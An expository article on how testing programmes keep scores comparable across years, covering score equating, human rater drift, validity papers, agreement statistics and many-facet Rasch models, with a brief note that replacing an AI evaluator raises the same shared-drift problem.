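# Rater drift detection and score equating in large-scale educational testing, and their use for successive AI evaluators

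## How test scores are made comparable, and what can move them

Testing programmes use score equating and rater drift detection to keep a score's meaning the same from one year to the next. School-leaving examinations, university admissions tests and national surveys of pupils' attainment run for decades, and schools, universities and governments compare their scores across years as if they were all on the same scale. Between sittings, however, programmes write new questions, partly so that students cannot simply learn last year's, and recruit new people to mark the answers. Equating deals with the change in questions, and rater drift detection deals with the change in markers.

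### From an essay to a reported score

New York State publishes enough of the procedure for its high-school examinations, the Regents, for an outsider to follow one essay from start to finish. The English examination consists of 24 multiple-choice questions, an argument essay worth up to 6 points and a short analysis of a text worth up to 4. The essay and the analysis are constructed-response questions, which students answer in their own words and someone must then judge. These questions are slow and expensive to score. McClellan, then director of human constructed-response scoring at the American testing organisation ETS, explains in *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010) that programmes use them anyway because they reach skills that multiple-choice questions measure poorly, such as setting out one's reasoning.

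A rater is a person or program that assigns scores to responses. Raters of the Regents essay use a rubric, a written description of what earns each score from 0 to 6. Under the New York State Education Department's *Directions for Scoring Regents Examinations* (2026), an essay that uses fewer than three of the supplied texts can score no higher than 3, and an essay copied entirely from the texts scores 0. But most of the scoring takes judgement, so the department also supplies two anchor papers for each score, which are example essays with their scores and a commentary. In the department's *Regents Exam in ELA Rating Guide* (2025), the commentary on a mid-scale essay about whether video games harm adolescents notes "weather" for "whether" and a formal style that the student could not keep up. Teachers study the anchor papers, score five practice papers alone and discuss the results. They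 then score the real essays, spending four to five minutes on each.

Two teachers score every essay independently, and neither may be the student's own. If they agree, the essay gets that score. If they are one point apart, it gets the average. If they are two or more points apart, a third teacher scores it, and the essay gets the median of the three scores.

Suppose the two teachers give the essay a 3 and a 4, so its score is 3.5. The essay has a weight of 4 in the New York State Education Department's *Scoring Key* (2026), so it contributes 14 points. If the student also answered 10 multiple-choice questions correctly and earned 2 points on the text analysis, which counts double, the total is 14 + 10 + 4 = 28 out of a possible 56. This total is a raw score, the sum of the points a student earned on a test. The department calls it a weighted raw score because of the multipliers. *Raw scores*,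 a guide from the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), explains that raw scores from different tests are not comparable because one test may be harder than another or have more questions.

Programmes therefore convert the raw score to a scale score, a number on a fixed reporting scale that should stand for the same level of achievement whichever questions the student faced. Tong and Kolen (2010) call constructing such a scale "scaling". The Regents scale runs from 0 to 100, and the usual pass mark is 65. The June 2026 version of the New York State Education Department's *Chart for Converting Total Weighted Raw Scores to Final Exam Scores* (2026) converts a raw score of 28 to 64, one point short of a pass. The department's August chart converts the same raw score to 65, a pass.

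The chart can fairly give 28 points in August a higher score than 28 points in June if the August questions were slightly harder, because the same total then represents slightly more achievement. The raters' judgement affects the result at least as much. If the more generous of the two teachers had given the essay a 3 instead of a 4, it would have contributed 12 points, the total would have been 26, and the August student would have received 63.

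### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that the same work would get the same score from a different rater or on a different day. Validity means that the score suits its purpose, so that the conclusions people draw from it are sound. McClellan gives the example of a programme that could measure students' height very reliably and learn nothing about their writing. McClellan also argues that a test cannot be valid without being reliable, because an inconsistent measurement cannot support a good decision about anyone.

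The Regents rule of having two teachers score each essay, with a possible third, protects reliability. Even complete agreement between the teachers would not establish validity, which here means that a 6-point score for an essay written from supplied texts captures the ability to argue in writing.

### Four things that move an average

Governments and newspapers look less at single students than at averages, and an average has more ways to go wrong. A test form is one version of a test, with its own set of questions, so the June and August examinations are two forms of one test. Imagine that students average 36 raw points on one June's form and that a year later, on a new form, the average is 34. Each of these accounts fits the fall exactly:

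- The students are weaker. On last year's form, with last year's raters, this year's group would also have averaged 34.
- The raters are stricter. The essays are as good as before, but teachers across the state now give them half a point less on average, and the essay counts four times.
- The questions are harder. The reading passages are denser, and the average student gets two more multiple-choice questions wrong.
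- The test conditions are different. The examination has moved from paper to computer, and the average student loses two points to scrolling and typing.

The test is meant to measure only changes in the students, but the questions and the raters can also move the average. These causes can combine, so a two-point drop could mean that students improved by one point while harder questions lowered scores by three. An unchanged average is no safer to interpret, because better students and stricter raters can cancel out. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives an example with two possible causes, in which the average on a 40-question test rises from 27 to 30 between years. Without further information, nobody can tell whether the students got better or the test form got easier.

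Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes testing conditions that can affect scores. Programmes control some of them, such as timing, layout, instructions and permitted aids, but not others, such as how much the result matters and how students prepare. Moses also reports studies for two large surveys, the American NAEP and the international TIMSS, in which fourth and eighth graders found the digital versions of questions harder.

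McClellan attributes shifts in raters' scoring to revised training materials, a change of emphasis in the training, or different people doing the scoring. Occasionally scores should shift, since an answer about whether Pluto is a planet, for example, may deserve credit in one decade but not the next. Subject experts then have to decide whether the question can still be used to compare years.

The size of the rater effect varies and can be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, summarises research on one programme whose essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The accumulated effect was less than one scale-score point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points. This is reassuring, but the result covers a single programme and comes from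 a company with a business interest in scoring. The effects also partly offset each other, which a programme cannot count on.

### One rater drifting, and all of them drifting together

Rater severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters, or than a reference, on the same responses. Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole group of raters, applies the rubric. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) used "rater drift" for one rater's progressive departure from shared criteria within a scoring session, and "scale instability" for cases where raters in different sessions applied the criteria differently. Later writers often use "rater drift" for both, and for a testing programme the two differ mostly in what it can detect.

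A single drifting rater is fairly easy to find. If one Regents teacher starts giving 2 to essays that colleagues score 4, those essays go to a third reader, and that teacher's code letter appears repeatedly on the record sheets. But if every teacher starts reading the rubric more strictly, an essay that would have earned a 4 last year earns a 3 from both of its readers. Because the two scores match, there is no third reading, and the student loses four raw points.

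The reason is arithmetic. To a first approximation, a score is made up like this:

score = quality of the essay + shift shared by all of this year's raters − this rater's own severity + chance

Subtracting one rater's score for an essay from another's removes the effect of the essay's quality, so the raters can be compared, but it also removes any shift in severity that both raters share. Only the difference in their individual severity remains, plus chance. Comparing more raters or more essays makes the estimate of that difference more precise but adds no information about the shared shift. In McClellan's words, raters "can agree and both be wrong in the same way." They would then look highly reliable while their scores lost validity. Detecting the shift requires scores from outside the current group, such as experts' agreed scores for certain papers or last year's scores for essays that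 this year's raters score again.

The same problem arises when a developer replaces an AI evaluator, a model that scores or compares outputs, with a newer one, because a change in the average score may come from the outputs or from the evaluator. Perfect agreement between two copies of the new evaluator does not show which caused the change. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) make the point about the automated engines that score test responses, where the problem arises even if the new engine is an improved version of the old one.

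### Equating, and looser ways of linking tests

Equating is a statistical adjustment that makes scores on different forms of the same test interchangeable. Kolen explains the need for it by considering two alternatives. A programme could report raw scores, but candidates who got an easier form would have an advantage. It could instead rescale the scores from every sitting to an average of 50, but if the August candidates were stronger than the February ones, students could gain an advantage by sitting the test in February. The average would also stay at 50 even if students improved or declined over time.

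Equating avoids both faults by estimating how much harder one form is than another for the same students. Programmes do this by giving both forms to one group, by dividing a group at random between them, or by putting some of the same questions on both. They then adjust the conversion to the reporting scale. In Kolen's example, a raw score of 28 on Form 1 converts to a scale score of 14. Form 2 is one point easier throughout, so a scale score of 14 requires a raw score of 29. Form 3 is one point easier than Form 2, so it requires 30.

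The conditions for calling such an adjustment an equating are strict. Moses lists six:

- Both forms measure the same thing.
- Students take both under the same conditions.
- Both forms are equally, and highly, reliable.
- A student of any given ability has no reason to prefer one form to the other.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever group of students the programme uses to estimate it.
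- The conversion from the new form to the old is the exact reverse of the conversion from old to new.

No real test meets all of these requirements perfectly, and Moses treats them as aspirations. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) describes two carefully equated forms that can still give different results. The forms match closely in difficulty, and randomly assigned groups would get virtually the same average on each, but because of rounding, no raw score on one form converts to exactly 200. If 200 is the mark for "proficient", the share of students who reach it differs by five percentage points between the forms.

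A more serious limit is that equating corrects for the difficulty of questions but assumes that raters and test conditions stay constant. If either changes, the calculation will attribute the effect to something else. For instance, if raters score an essay question that appears on both forms more strictly the second time, the new group of students will look weaker than it is.

Linking is any method that relates scores on one test to scores on another, and equating is its most demanding kind. The two big American admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, are different tests, so the published tables that match their scores are concordances, which align two score distributions without making the scores interchangeable. Moses shows why with one such table, in which mathematics made up half of the SAT total but a quarter of the ACT total, and the matching scores differed for men and women. A concordance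 therefore depends on who took the tests. Prediction is a still looser kind of linking, because a formula that best predicts SAT scores from ACT scores can't be reversed to give the best predictions of ACT scores from SAT scores.

Scale drift is a gradual change in the meaning of a reported score, and it can happen even when every form is equated. In Kolen's example, Form 3 is placed on the reporting scale through Form 2, so any error in placing Form 2 passes to Form 3 and to every form linked through it. Puhan (2007), in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores*, describes how error can build up along a chain of equatings until scores from two chains, or two periods, are no longer comparable. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, point out that the adjustments would be tiny with large, representative samples, a stable student population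 and nearly identical forms. Programmes that test all year round are far from these conditions because they need more forms and equate each one on fewer students.

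## Checking human raters while scoring is under way

Large programmes try to catch rater drift during scoring, while they can still correct the scores. Each check compares a rater's score either with one that experts set beforehand or with another current rater's score. Only comparison with the experts' score can show that the whole group has drifted.

### Anchor papers, training and the qualifying set

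Rhode Island uses Massachusetts's school tests under licence. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes how staff decide what kind of response earns each score. After a question's trial run, specialists from the testing company Cognia and the Massachusetts education department score and discuss a sample of responses. They revise the rubric where necessary, agree final scores, and approve the anchor papers and practice papers. This process doesn't measure how closely the experts agreed initially unless they also record their own scores before the discussion. Raczynski kept such scores for a state writing test in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (2014), assuming that essays that divide experts are harder for everyone to score.

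The wording of the rubric also affects how well raters agree. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that gave 3 points for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. Under the revised version, a response had to include the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement by up to 30%. The article reports no loss of validity, though a rubric that counts details could easily stop rewarding thoroughness.

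Training then teaches raters to apply the agreed scores. Under the Massachusetts education department's guide, *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, scorers first answer the question themselves, then study the rubric and example papers, score a training pack, discuss it, and score a qualifying pack. Anyone who fails twice may not score that question. Discussion may matter less than one would expect. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 raters to group or self-paced training and had them all score the same 50 essays, and the self-paced raters were just as accurate.

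A qualifying set is usually short, so luck plays a large part in who passes. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied a programme in which raters had to match the expert score on 7 of 10 papers in either of two sets, without missing any score in that set by two points or more. Leaving aside the rule on large misses, a candidate who matches the expert score only 60% of the time would pass a given set 38% of the time, and at least one of the two sets 62% of the time. Qualifying results weakly predicted accuracy in live scoring. Raters who had made a large miss in qualifying were later off by an extra 0.02 points per response.

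The California Department of Education's *Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026) shows how one state now handles these stages. Every rater, however experienced, must train on all the anchor and training papers and qualify. Essay raters must pass a separate qualifying set for each essay question, and their training can take five days. Raters of essays and of short writing and research answers then score an extra batch of validity papers in a practice system, and they start live scoring only if they are accurate enough.

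California also uses the same anchor papers every year, many of them from a 2014 trial, which ties each year's raters to the same examples. But each summer the scoring company adds guidance on questions where raters did badly and on valid approaches that the original papers do not cover. This should make the scores more accurate, though McClellan lists revisions to training materials among the causes of shifts between years.

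### Three agreement statistics

Qualifying sets, validity papers and second scoring all produce pairs of scores. For *n* papers, let *a* be the expert's score and *b* the rater's:

exact agreement = number of papers where *a* = *b* ÷ *n*

adjacent agreement = number of papers where *a* and *b* are one point apart ÷ *n*

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − *D* ÷ *C*

*D* is the average of (*a* − *b*)² over the papers. *C* is the average of (*a* − *b*)² over every possible pairing of an expert score with a rater score, which is the disagreement expected if the rater had given the same scores in random order. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss.

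Suppose two raters score the same ten papers on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Rater A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3.1 |

Both raters have 60% exact and 40% adjacent agreement, and *D* is 0.4 for both. *C* is 4.5 for Rater A and 4.9 for Rater B, which gives kappas of 0.91 and 0.92. Rater A's misses cancel out, while Rater B is too strict on four papers out of ten and still gets the slightly higher kappa. None of the three statistics shows whether a rater's misses are too high or too low, so a programme that wants to detect drift also has to compare average scores.

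Adjacent agreement is the easiest of the three to misread, because many programmes add it to exact agreement and report the sum. On one question in the published statistics for MTEL, the Massachusetts licensing test for teachers, two scorers were within one point of each other 98.7% of the time but gave the same score only 67.4% of the time. Raczynski counted only exact matches because more than 99% of scores in the study were within one point of the experts', which left little to compare. On a scale from 0 to 2, a rater who gave every paper a 1 would never be more than one point out but would have a kappa of 0.

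Kappa has a different weakness because it depends on how widely the papers' scores are spread. If the experts had given five papers a 3 and five a 4, and a rater had swapped two of each, exact agreement would still be 60% but kappa would be only 0.2. A kappa from one question is therefore a poor standard for another question with a different mix of papers.

### Validity papers

Once live scoring starts, the computer system slips validity papers among students' responses. Validity papers made up 5% of the responses in Palermo's programme. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives the examples of one programme that used about 1 in 20 and another, whose raters worked only once a year, that used 1 in 10.

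English exam boards call these papers seeds. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from the examinations regulator Ofqual, explains that each seed has a definitive mark and a tolerance, which is the allowed margin around that mark. An examiner who goes outside the tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Under *Marking of examination scripts*, a guide from the Welsh board WJEC, examiners must mark eight seeds for each question, and those who fall short are blocked until they have talked to their team leader.

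The check can only be as accurate as the expert score. ETS wants several experts to agree on that score. In England, senior examiners may set it together or alone, according to Cambridge Assessment's *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*.

A few validity papers reveal very little about one rater. Suppose a programme flags any rater who gets 6 or fewer of 10 correct. For a rater who is right with probability *p* on each paper, the chance of exactly *k* correct is:

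P(*k*) = [10! ÷ (*k*! (10 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

A rater who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 6 or fewer of the 10 papers correct, so the rule flags about one good rater in eight. A rater who has slipped to 60% has a 38% chance of getting 7 or more correct, so the rule misses more than a third of such raters. With 40 papers and a cut-off of 28, the false alarms fall to 9% and the misses to 7%. If 1 response in 20 is a validity paper, though, a rater has to score 800 responses to meet 40 of them.

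Validity papers reveal a shift in the whole group much sooner than drift in a single rater. If 1,000 raters each score 10 validity papers, the programme has 10,000 comparisons, and a fall in average accuracy from 80% to 78% would stand out clearly from chance variation.

Each month, one of ETS's example programmes calculates kappa for the whole group of raters and compares it with the previous two years, when the values for validity papers were between 0.78 and 0.85. Staff investigate if a month's value falls outside that range or if the values move in one direction for several months.

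Palermo used validity papers from a whole scoring season to find the sources of scoring inaccuracy. In spring 2017, about 1.7 million students in 11 American states and territories took the same English test, and 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 validity papers. Palermo analysed only the short answers, worth 0 to 2 points, leaving out the full essays. The raters' scores differed from the expert scores by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to a one-point error on about one paper in seven.

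Differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in the size of these misses. Differences between raters accounted for 3%, between questions 3% and between teams 1%, and 71% was unexplained. Raters' experience, education and current work as a teacher made no difference, and raters at home were as accurate as those in a scoring centre. Evening raters were slightly less accurate than daytime raters, by 0.012 points.

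Individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day, but the average size of the group's errors hardly changed over the season. This is good evidence that training and monitoring kept the raters about equally accurate. It is weaker evidence about drift, because Palermo measured the size of each error and ignored its direction. If the raters had been a point too generous on every seventh paper in the first week and a point too strict on every seventh paper in the last, the average size of the errors would have stayed the same while the average score fell by about 0.3 points. The data also cover only one season, so they can't be used to detect shifts between years. Palermo works for the scoring company Measurement Incorporated.

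### How validity papers can mislead

A validity paper works only if the rater thinks it is a student's live response. Palermo lists raters' awareness of being monitored as a limitation of earlier studies. Raters can also run out of new validity papers. Palermo's data had about 35 per question, so if one in every 20 responses was a validity paper, a rater would have seen them all after about 700 responses to that question and then started seeing repeats. Raters who recognise a paper may remember its score or read it more carefully, and either way they look more accurate than they are. One warning sign is a rater who does well on validity papers but often disagrees with second raters.

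Raters are less likely to recognize fresh papers, but experts have to score those papers, and this year's experts may have drifted. Trend rescoring guards against this drift by having this year's raters score a sample of earlier responses again.

Experts also tend to choose papers on which they can easily agree, but drift shows first on papers near the border between two scores. If a rater becomes a quarter of a point stricter, a clear 4 is still a 4, but a weak 4 becomes a 3. A set of clear cases can therefore fail to reveal a small drift that changes the scores of students near the borders.

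Palermo found that responses with sophisticated vocabulary and varied sentences were harder to score, and recommends including such features in training and validity papers. The problem may grow as scoring engines handle more of the easier responses. In California, about 15% of the responses that go through automated scoring, those with the lowest engine confidence, go to expert raters. In Rhode Island the figure for writing is 10%. Clear validity papers are quite unlike the other responses these raters score.

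### Second scoring and backreading

In second scoring, another rater independently scores a random share of the responses. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* puts the usual share in American state programmes at 10–20%, and it was 15% in Palermo's programme. NCES, the federal agency that runs the NAEP survey, has 5% of responses scored twice when there are many responses and 25% when there are few, because the reliability of an agreement statistic depends more on the number of papers scored twice than on the percentage.

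Human second scores are now sometimes used to check automated first scores. In guidance updated in September 2025, Massachusetts DESE describes this approach for essays in grades 3 to 8, with 10% of them receiving a human second score.

Second scoring produces agreement statistics for each question and each rater. One of ETS's example programmes investigates when the kappa between raters falls below 0.75, or below 0.80 for validity papers. Low agreement does not show which of two raters is wrong. Measurement Incorporated points out that if a programme uses second scores to correct only the disagreements it finds, students in the sample get a correction that others with the same problem do not.

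Backreading is more flexible, because supervisors can choose whose work to look at. In one of ETS's examples, each supervisor watches 12 raters and backreads at least one or two responses per rater in each session, with more for raters who did badly on validity papers. Backreading can show why a rater's scores are wrong. For instance, the rater may be marking down essays for spelling when the rubric gives spelling little weight. ETS warns, however, that a supervisor's own score is less authoritative than an agreed expert score. A supervisor who talks to the same team every day can also drift with it.

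The result also depends on whether the supervisor sees the first score. WJEC's team leaders check paper scripts that already carry the examiner's marks, 25 of them from the first third of the examiner's work. A supervisor who sees a 3 on a borderline essay will tend to ask whether a 3 is defensible, and it usually is, even if they might have given the essay a 4 without seeing the score. Visible scores therefore tend to produce too much agreement, especially on the borderline papers where drift begins. Hiding them takes longer because the supervisor has to score each paper independently.

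### Recalibration sets

A recalibration set is a group of papers with agreed scores that raters score at the start of a session or after a break, to bring them back to the same reading of the rubric. The usual measure is the share of a rater's scores that match the agreed ones. Raters who do badly get more training or are left out of the session. Because raters know they are being tested, the result shows how well they can apply the rubric, and they may apply it less well late in the day.

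Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied how often raters need to calibrate when scoring the GRE, ETS's admissions test for graduate schools. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays, all from one of two types of essay question. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three scoring days. The researchers concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to reduce accuracy, though accuracy may depend on the type of question.

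The finding applies to experienced raters over a few days, and the mix of scores among the study's essays may not have matched that in live scoring. ETS also has a financial interest in the finding, since it would save money by not calibrating daily. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that in live GRE scoring, raters were less accurate the more days they had been away. Together, the two studies favour calibrating after an absence over calibrating every morning.

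### Retraining, dismissal and rescoring

When a rater falls below the threshold, ETS recommends retraining them or removing them, either permanently or until they improve. The programme may also check a sample of the rater's earlier scores, or discard all of those scores and have other raters rescore the papers. It should write down in advance what triggers each step.

The small sample in each check is a reason not to dismiss a rater on a single flag. Under the 6-out-of-10 rule, a rater who is right 80% of the time has a 72% chance of being flagged at least once in ten separate checks. A flag is better treated as a reason to backread more of the rater's work.

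Deciding how far back to rescore is harder. If 1 paper in 20 is a validity paper, a rater scores about 190 student responses for every ten validity papers. A rater whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% just after passing a check will give about 38 more wrong scores by the next check than if their accuracy had held, and then has a 38% chance of passing again. On average, such a rater fails a check after about 320 papers. Since nobody knows when the slip began, the cautious course is to rescore everything since the last check that gave convincing evidence of accuracy, which may be several checks back.

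When the whole group does badly, replacing individual raters will not help. ETS suggests revising the rubric, adding example papers, retraining everyone or withdrawing the question. If the scores are too poor to keep, the programme may have to discard them and score the responses again.

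## Statistical models of rater severity over time

Validity papers and second scores give a supervisor only a few comparisons for each rater. A statistical model can use every score a rater gives, provided it can separate the rater's severity from the quality of the work that rater received.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for questions that are either right or wrong. In this model, a student's chance of success depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre extended the model to raters in 1989, and explains the extension in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a help page for the software that fits it. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the students, the questions or the raters. For a question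 scored on a scale, the model is:

ln[P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)] = *θ* − *β* − *α* − *τ*(*k*)

- P(*k*) is the probability that the student gets score *k*, and P(*k* − 1) is the probability of the next score down. The left-hand side, the natural logarithm of their ratio, is the log-odds of the higher score.
- *θ* is the student's ability.
- *β* is the difficulty of the question.
- *α* is the severity of the rater.
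- *τ*(*k*) is the step threshold, which is how hard it is to get *k* instead of *k* − 1, whoever the student and the rater are.

All these terms are in logits. At 0 logits, two neighbouring scores are equally likely. At 1 logit, the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower, and at 2 logits it is 7.4 times as likely.

Suppose a student with an ability of 1 answers a question of difficulty 0, scored from 1 to 4, with step thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. For a severe rater, with *α* = 1, the first three terms come to 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the thresholds gives log-odds of 2, 0 and −2. A score of 2 is therefore 7.4 times as likely as a 1, a 3 is as likely as a 2, and a 4 is 7.4 times less likely than a 3. Since the four probabilities must add up to 1, they are 6%, 44%, 44% and 6%. The same steps for two other raters give:

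| Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*α* = −1) | 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 3.4 |
| Average (*α* = 0) | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 3.0 |
| Severe (*α* = 1) | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.5 |

The same paper scores 0.9 points lower with the severe rater than with the lenient one. The score expected from a rater of average severity, here 3.0, is called the fair score, and a programme can report it instead of the score the student received.

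Nobody knows the abilities and severities beforehand, so the software starts from rough guesses. It calculates the total score the model predicts for each student, question and rater, and adjusts the guesses until the predicted totals match the real ones.

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes of the TestDaF Institute, applies the model to 18 raters of a German writing test. Despite extensive training, the raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, almost a third as wide as the range of the students' ability. The expected score for an average essay was 4.23 from the most lenient rater and 3.00 from the most severe, on a scale with a top score of 5. Raw averages would have missed some of these differences. Two raters gave average scores of 3.45 and 3.48, but their fair averages were 3.15 and 3.94 because the stricter one had received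 much better essays.

Whether to correct scores in this way depends on what a programme wants from its raters. Linacre writes that most educational programmes want raters to act like "scoring machines", and so have little interest in adjusting results for severity. Medical examiners, who use the software more, treat raters as independent experts who may differ as long as each is consistent. A programme that wants uniform raters can still use the model to decide whom to retrain.

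The model gives each rater a single severity for all students and all parts of the rubric, which is often too simple. The German raters scored each essay on three criteria, and in 10 of the 54 rater-criterion pairs, the rater was clearly harsher or more generous than their overall severity predicted.

### Raters must share papers

The model can compare two raters only if a chain of shared papers links them. If Raters A and B score one set of students and Raters C and D score another, low scores from A and B could mean that they are severe or that their students are weak. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that comparisons within each pair are still sound. The standard errors do not change, so a programme that checks only those would miss the problem.

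A connected design doesn't need many scorings. With ten students and four raters, having everyone score everything takes 40 scorings per question. If all four raters score one student's paper and the other nine papers go to one rater each, 13 scorings are enough to put all the raters on one scale. In the German test, one rater similarly scored two extra essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those 34 essays, the panel would have split into three groups that could not be compared with each other.

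Estimates are less precise when few papers are scored by more than one rater. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of assigning papers to raters when only some papers get more than one score. Among these designs, standard errors were smallest when every rater scored the same linking set, but they were still larger than when two raters scored every student.

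### Testing whether a rater has moved

The simplest way to add time to the model is to give each period, such as a day or a week, its own term. This lets the average score rise or fall between periods but still treats each rater's severity as fixed relative to the others. To find individual raters who drift, the analyst also adds an interaction between rater and period:

ln[P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)] = *θ* − *β* − *α* − *δ* − *φ* − *τ*(*k*)

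Here *δ* is the shift for the period, and *φ* is this rater's extra severity in that period. The test statistic *t* is the estimate of *φ* divided by its standard error. A common rule flags the rater when *t* is above 2 or below −2.

The test can detect smaller drifts when the rater has scored more essays. In the German data, the standard error of a rater's severity was 0.30 logits after 20 essays and 0.15 after 68. If a rater scores 20 essays in each of two weeks, the difference between the two weekly severities has a standard error of about √(0.30² + 0.30²) = 0.42. To reach a *t* of 2, the rater's severity would have to change by about 0.85 logits, or 0.4 of a score point on the scale in the worked example. With 68 essays a week, a change half that size would be enough.

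If a programme checks each of 100 raters for drift in each of five periods, it runs 500 significance tests, and at the usual 5% level about 25 would flag a rater even if nobody had drifted. The Council of Europe guide recommends a stricter significance level when there are many comparisons. Once drift is established, the analyst can treat the person as two raters, one before the change and one after it, and so keep the earlier scores.

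Not every kind of drift is a change in severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, simulated raters with several patterns and checked which ones a Rasch analysis could find:

| Simulated pattern | What changes over time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy and recency | Whether early or late papers get higher scores | Found, especially when the effect was moderate or large |
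| Centrality and extremism | How far the rater uses the ends of the scale | Found, especially when the effect was moderate or large |
| Practice and fatigue | How accurate the rater is | Found more than half the time only when the effect was very large |

The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended level throughout. The weak result for practice and fatigue makes sense, because a tired rater who makes more mistakes in both directions still gives the same average score. Only the scatter of the scores grows, and measuring scatter well takes many papers. Programmes concerned about tired raters are therefore better off using validity papers, which measure accuracy directly.

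Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for these subtler changes in real scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American students take for university credit. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used particular score points. Tracking only average severity could have missed both kinds of change.

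Only one reader scored each essay on the Advanced Placement examination, so the readers had no papers in common. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, linked the readers by giving them copies of benchmark essays with agreed scores, much like validity papers.

### Severity that depends on its previous value

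The interaction test treats a rater's severity on Tuesday as unrelated to the same rater's severity on Monday. Real raters are steadier than that. Many hardly change, and those who do often move gradually. A Bayesian version of the model, which combines the data with a prior assumption about how severity behaves, uses this fact:

severity today = severity yesterday + a random change

Each rater has their own *σ*, the typical size of the random change in their severity. It summarises how much the rater drifts, and is near zero for a stable rater. The sequence of a rater's severity values is a Markov chain, because each value depends only on the one before it.

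A test of the model used essays by 134 Japanese university students. Ten raters scored all of them on a five-point rubric over four days, taking a quarter of the essays each day in a random order. Five more raters scored the same essays with deliberate faults, as instructed. One grew stricter each day, one grew more lenient, one swung between stricter and more lenient, and two misused the score points. The model recovered all five patterns. Of the ten ordinary raters, one changed noticeably in severity from day to day, three moved in one direction for part of the time, and six stayed roughly stable.

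The comparison model in this test also gave each rater a separate severity for each day, but it did not link the days. On the real essays, the linked model fitted better by both statistical criteria, whether or not the misbehaving raters were included.

In simulations, where the true severities are known, linking the days helped most when scores were scarce, as they normally are in a large programme. On a scale where raters' starting severities have a standard deviation of 1, linking reduced the typical error in a rater's estimated daily severity by 0.08 when every rater scored every student, by 0.09 with three raters per student, and by 0.12 with two. The simulated scores came from the linked model itself, so they were bound to favour it to some extent.

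The prior assumption about drift can also mislead. When the researchers assumed almost no drift, the model smoothed out real changes, and when they assumed a lot, stable raters appeared to drift. The choice matters little with plenty of data, but a programme with only two scores per essay should try several settings before concluding that a rater has drifted.

### Why the models can miss a drift that all raters share

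All these models compare raters with one another, so a shift that all raters share cancels out. In the equation, raising every rater's severity by 0.5 and every student's ability by 0.5 leaves the result exactly as it was:

(*θ* + 0.5) − *β* − (*α* + 0.5) − *τ*(*k*) = *θ* − *β* − *α* − *τ*(*k*)

The analyst cannot tell from the scores alone which of these two accounts is correct, so they have to fix a zero point. The usual choice, as in the Council of Europe guide, is to set the raters' average severity to zero. This does no harm within a single scoring session, but a programme that does it separately every year assumes that average severity never changes.

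Suppose the average student has an ability of 1 in both years, and every rater becomes 0.5 logits more severe in the second. On the question in the worked example, the average student's expected score falls from 2.98 to 2.74. Because the model sets average severity to zero in both years, its estimate of average ability wrongly falls from 1 to 0.5. Its predictions still match the data perfectly, and no rater stands out from the others.

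Anchoring separates a change in average rater severity from a change in student ability. The programme mixes into the second year's scoring some papers whose place on the ability scale it established in the first year, and it holds those values constant while the software estimates everything else. It must also stop setting the second year's average severity to zero. If a paper with a fixed value of 1 now averages 2.74 instead of 2.98, the paper has not changed, so the estimate of average severity must rise to 0.5. The new students' ability then comes out at its true value of 1. Anchoring only one rater's severity would also fix the scale, but it would assume that this rater had not drifted.

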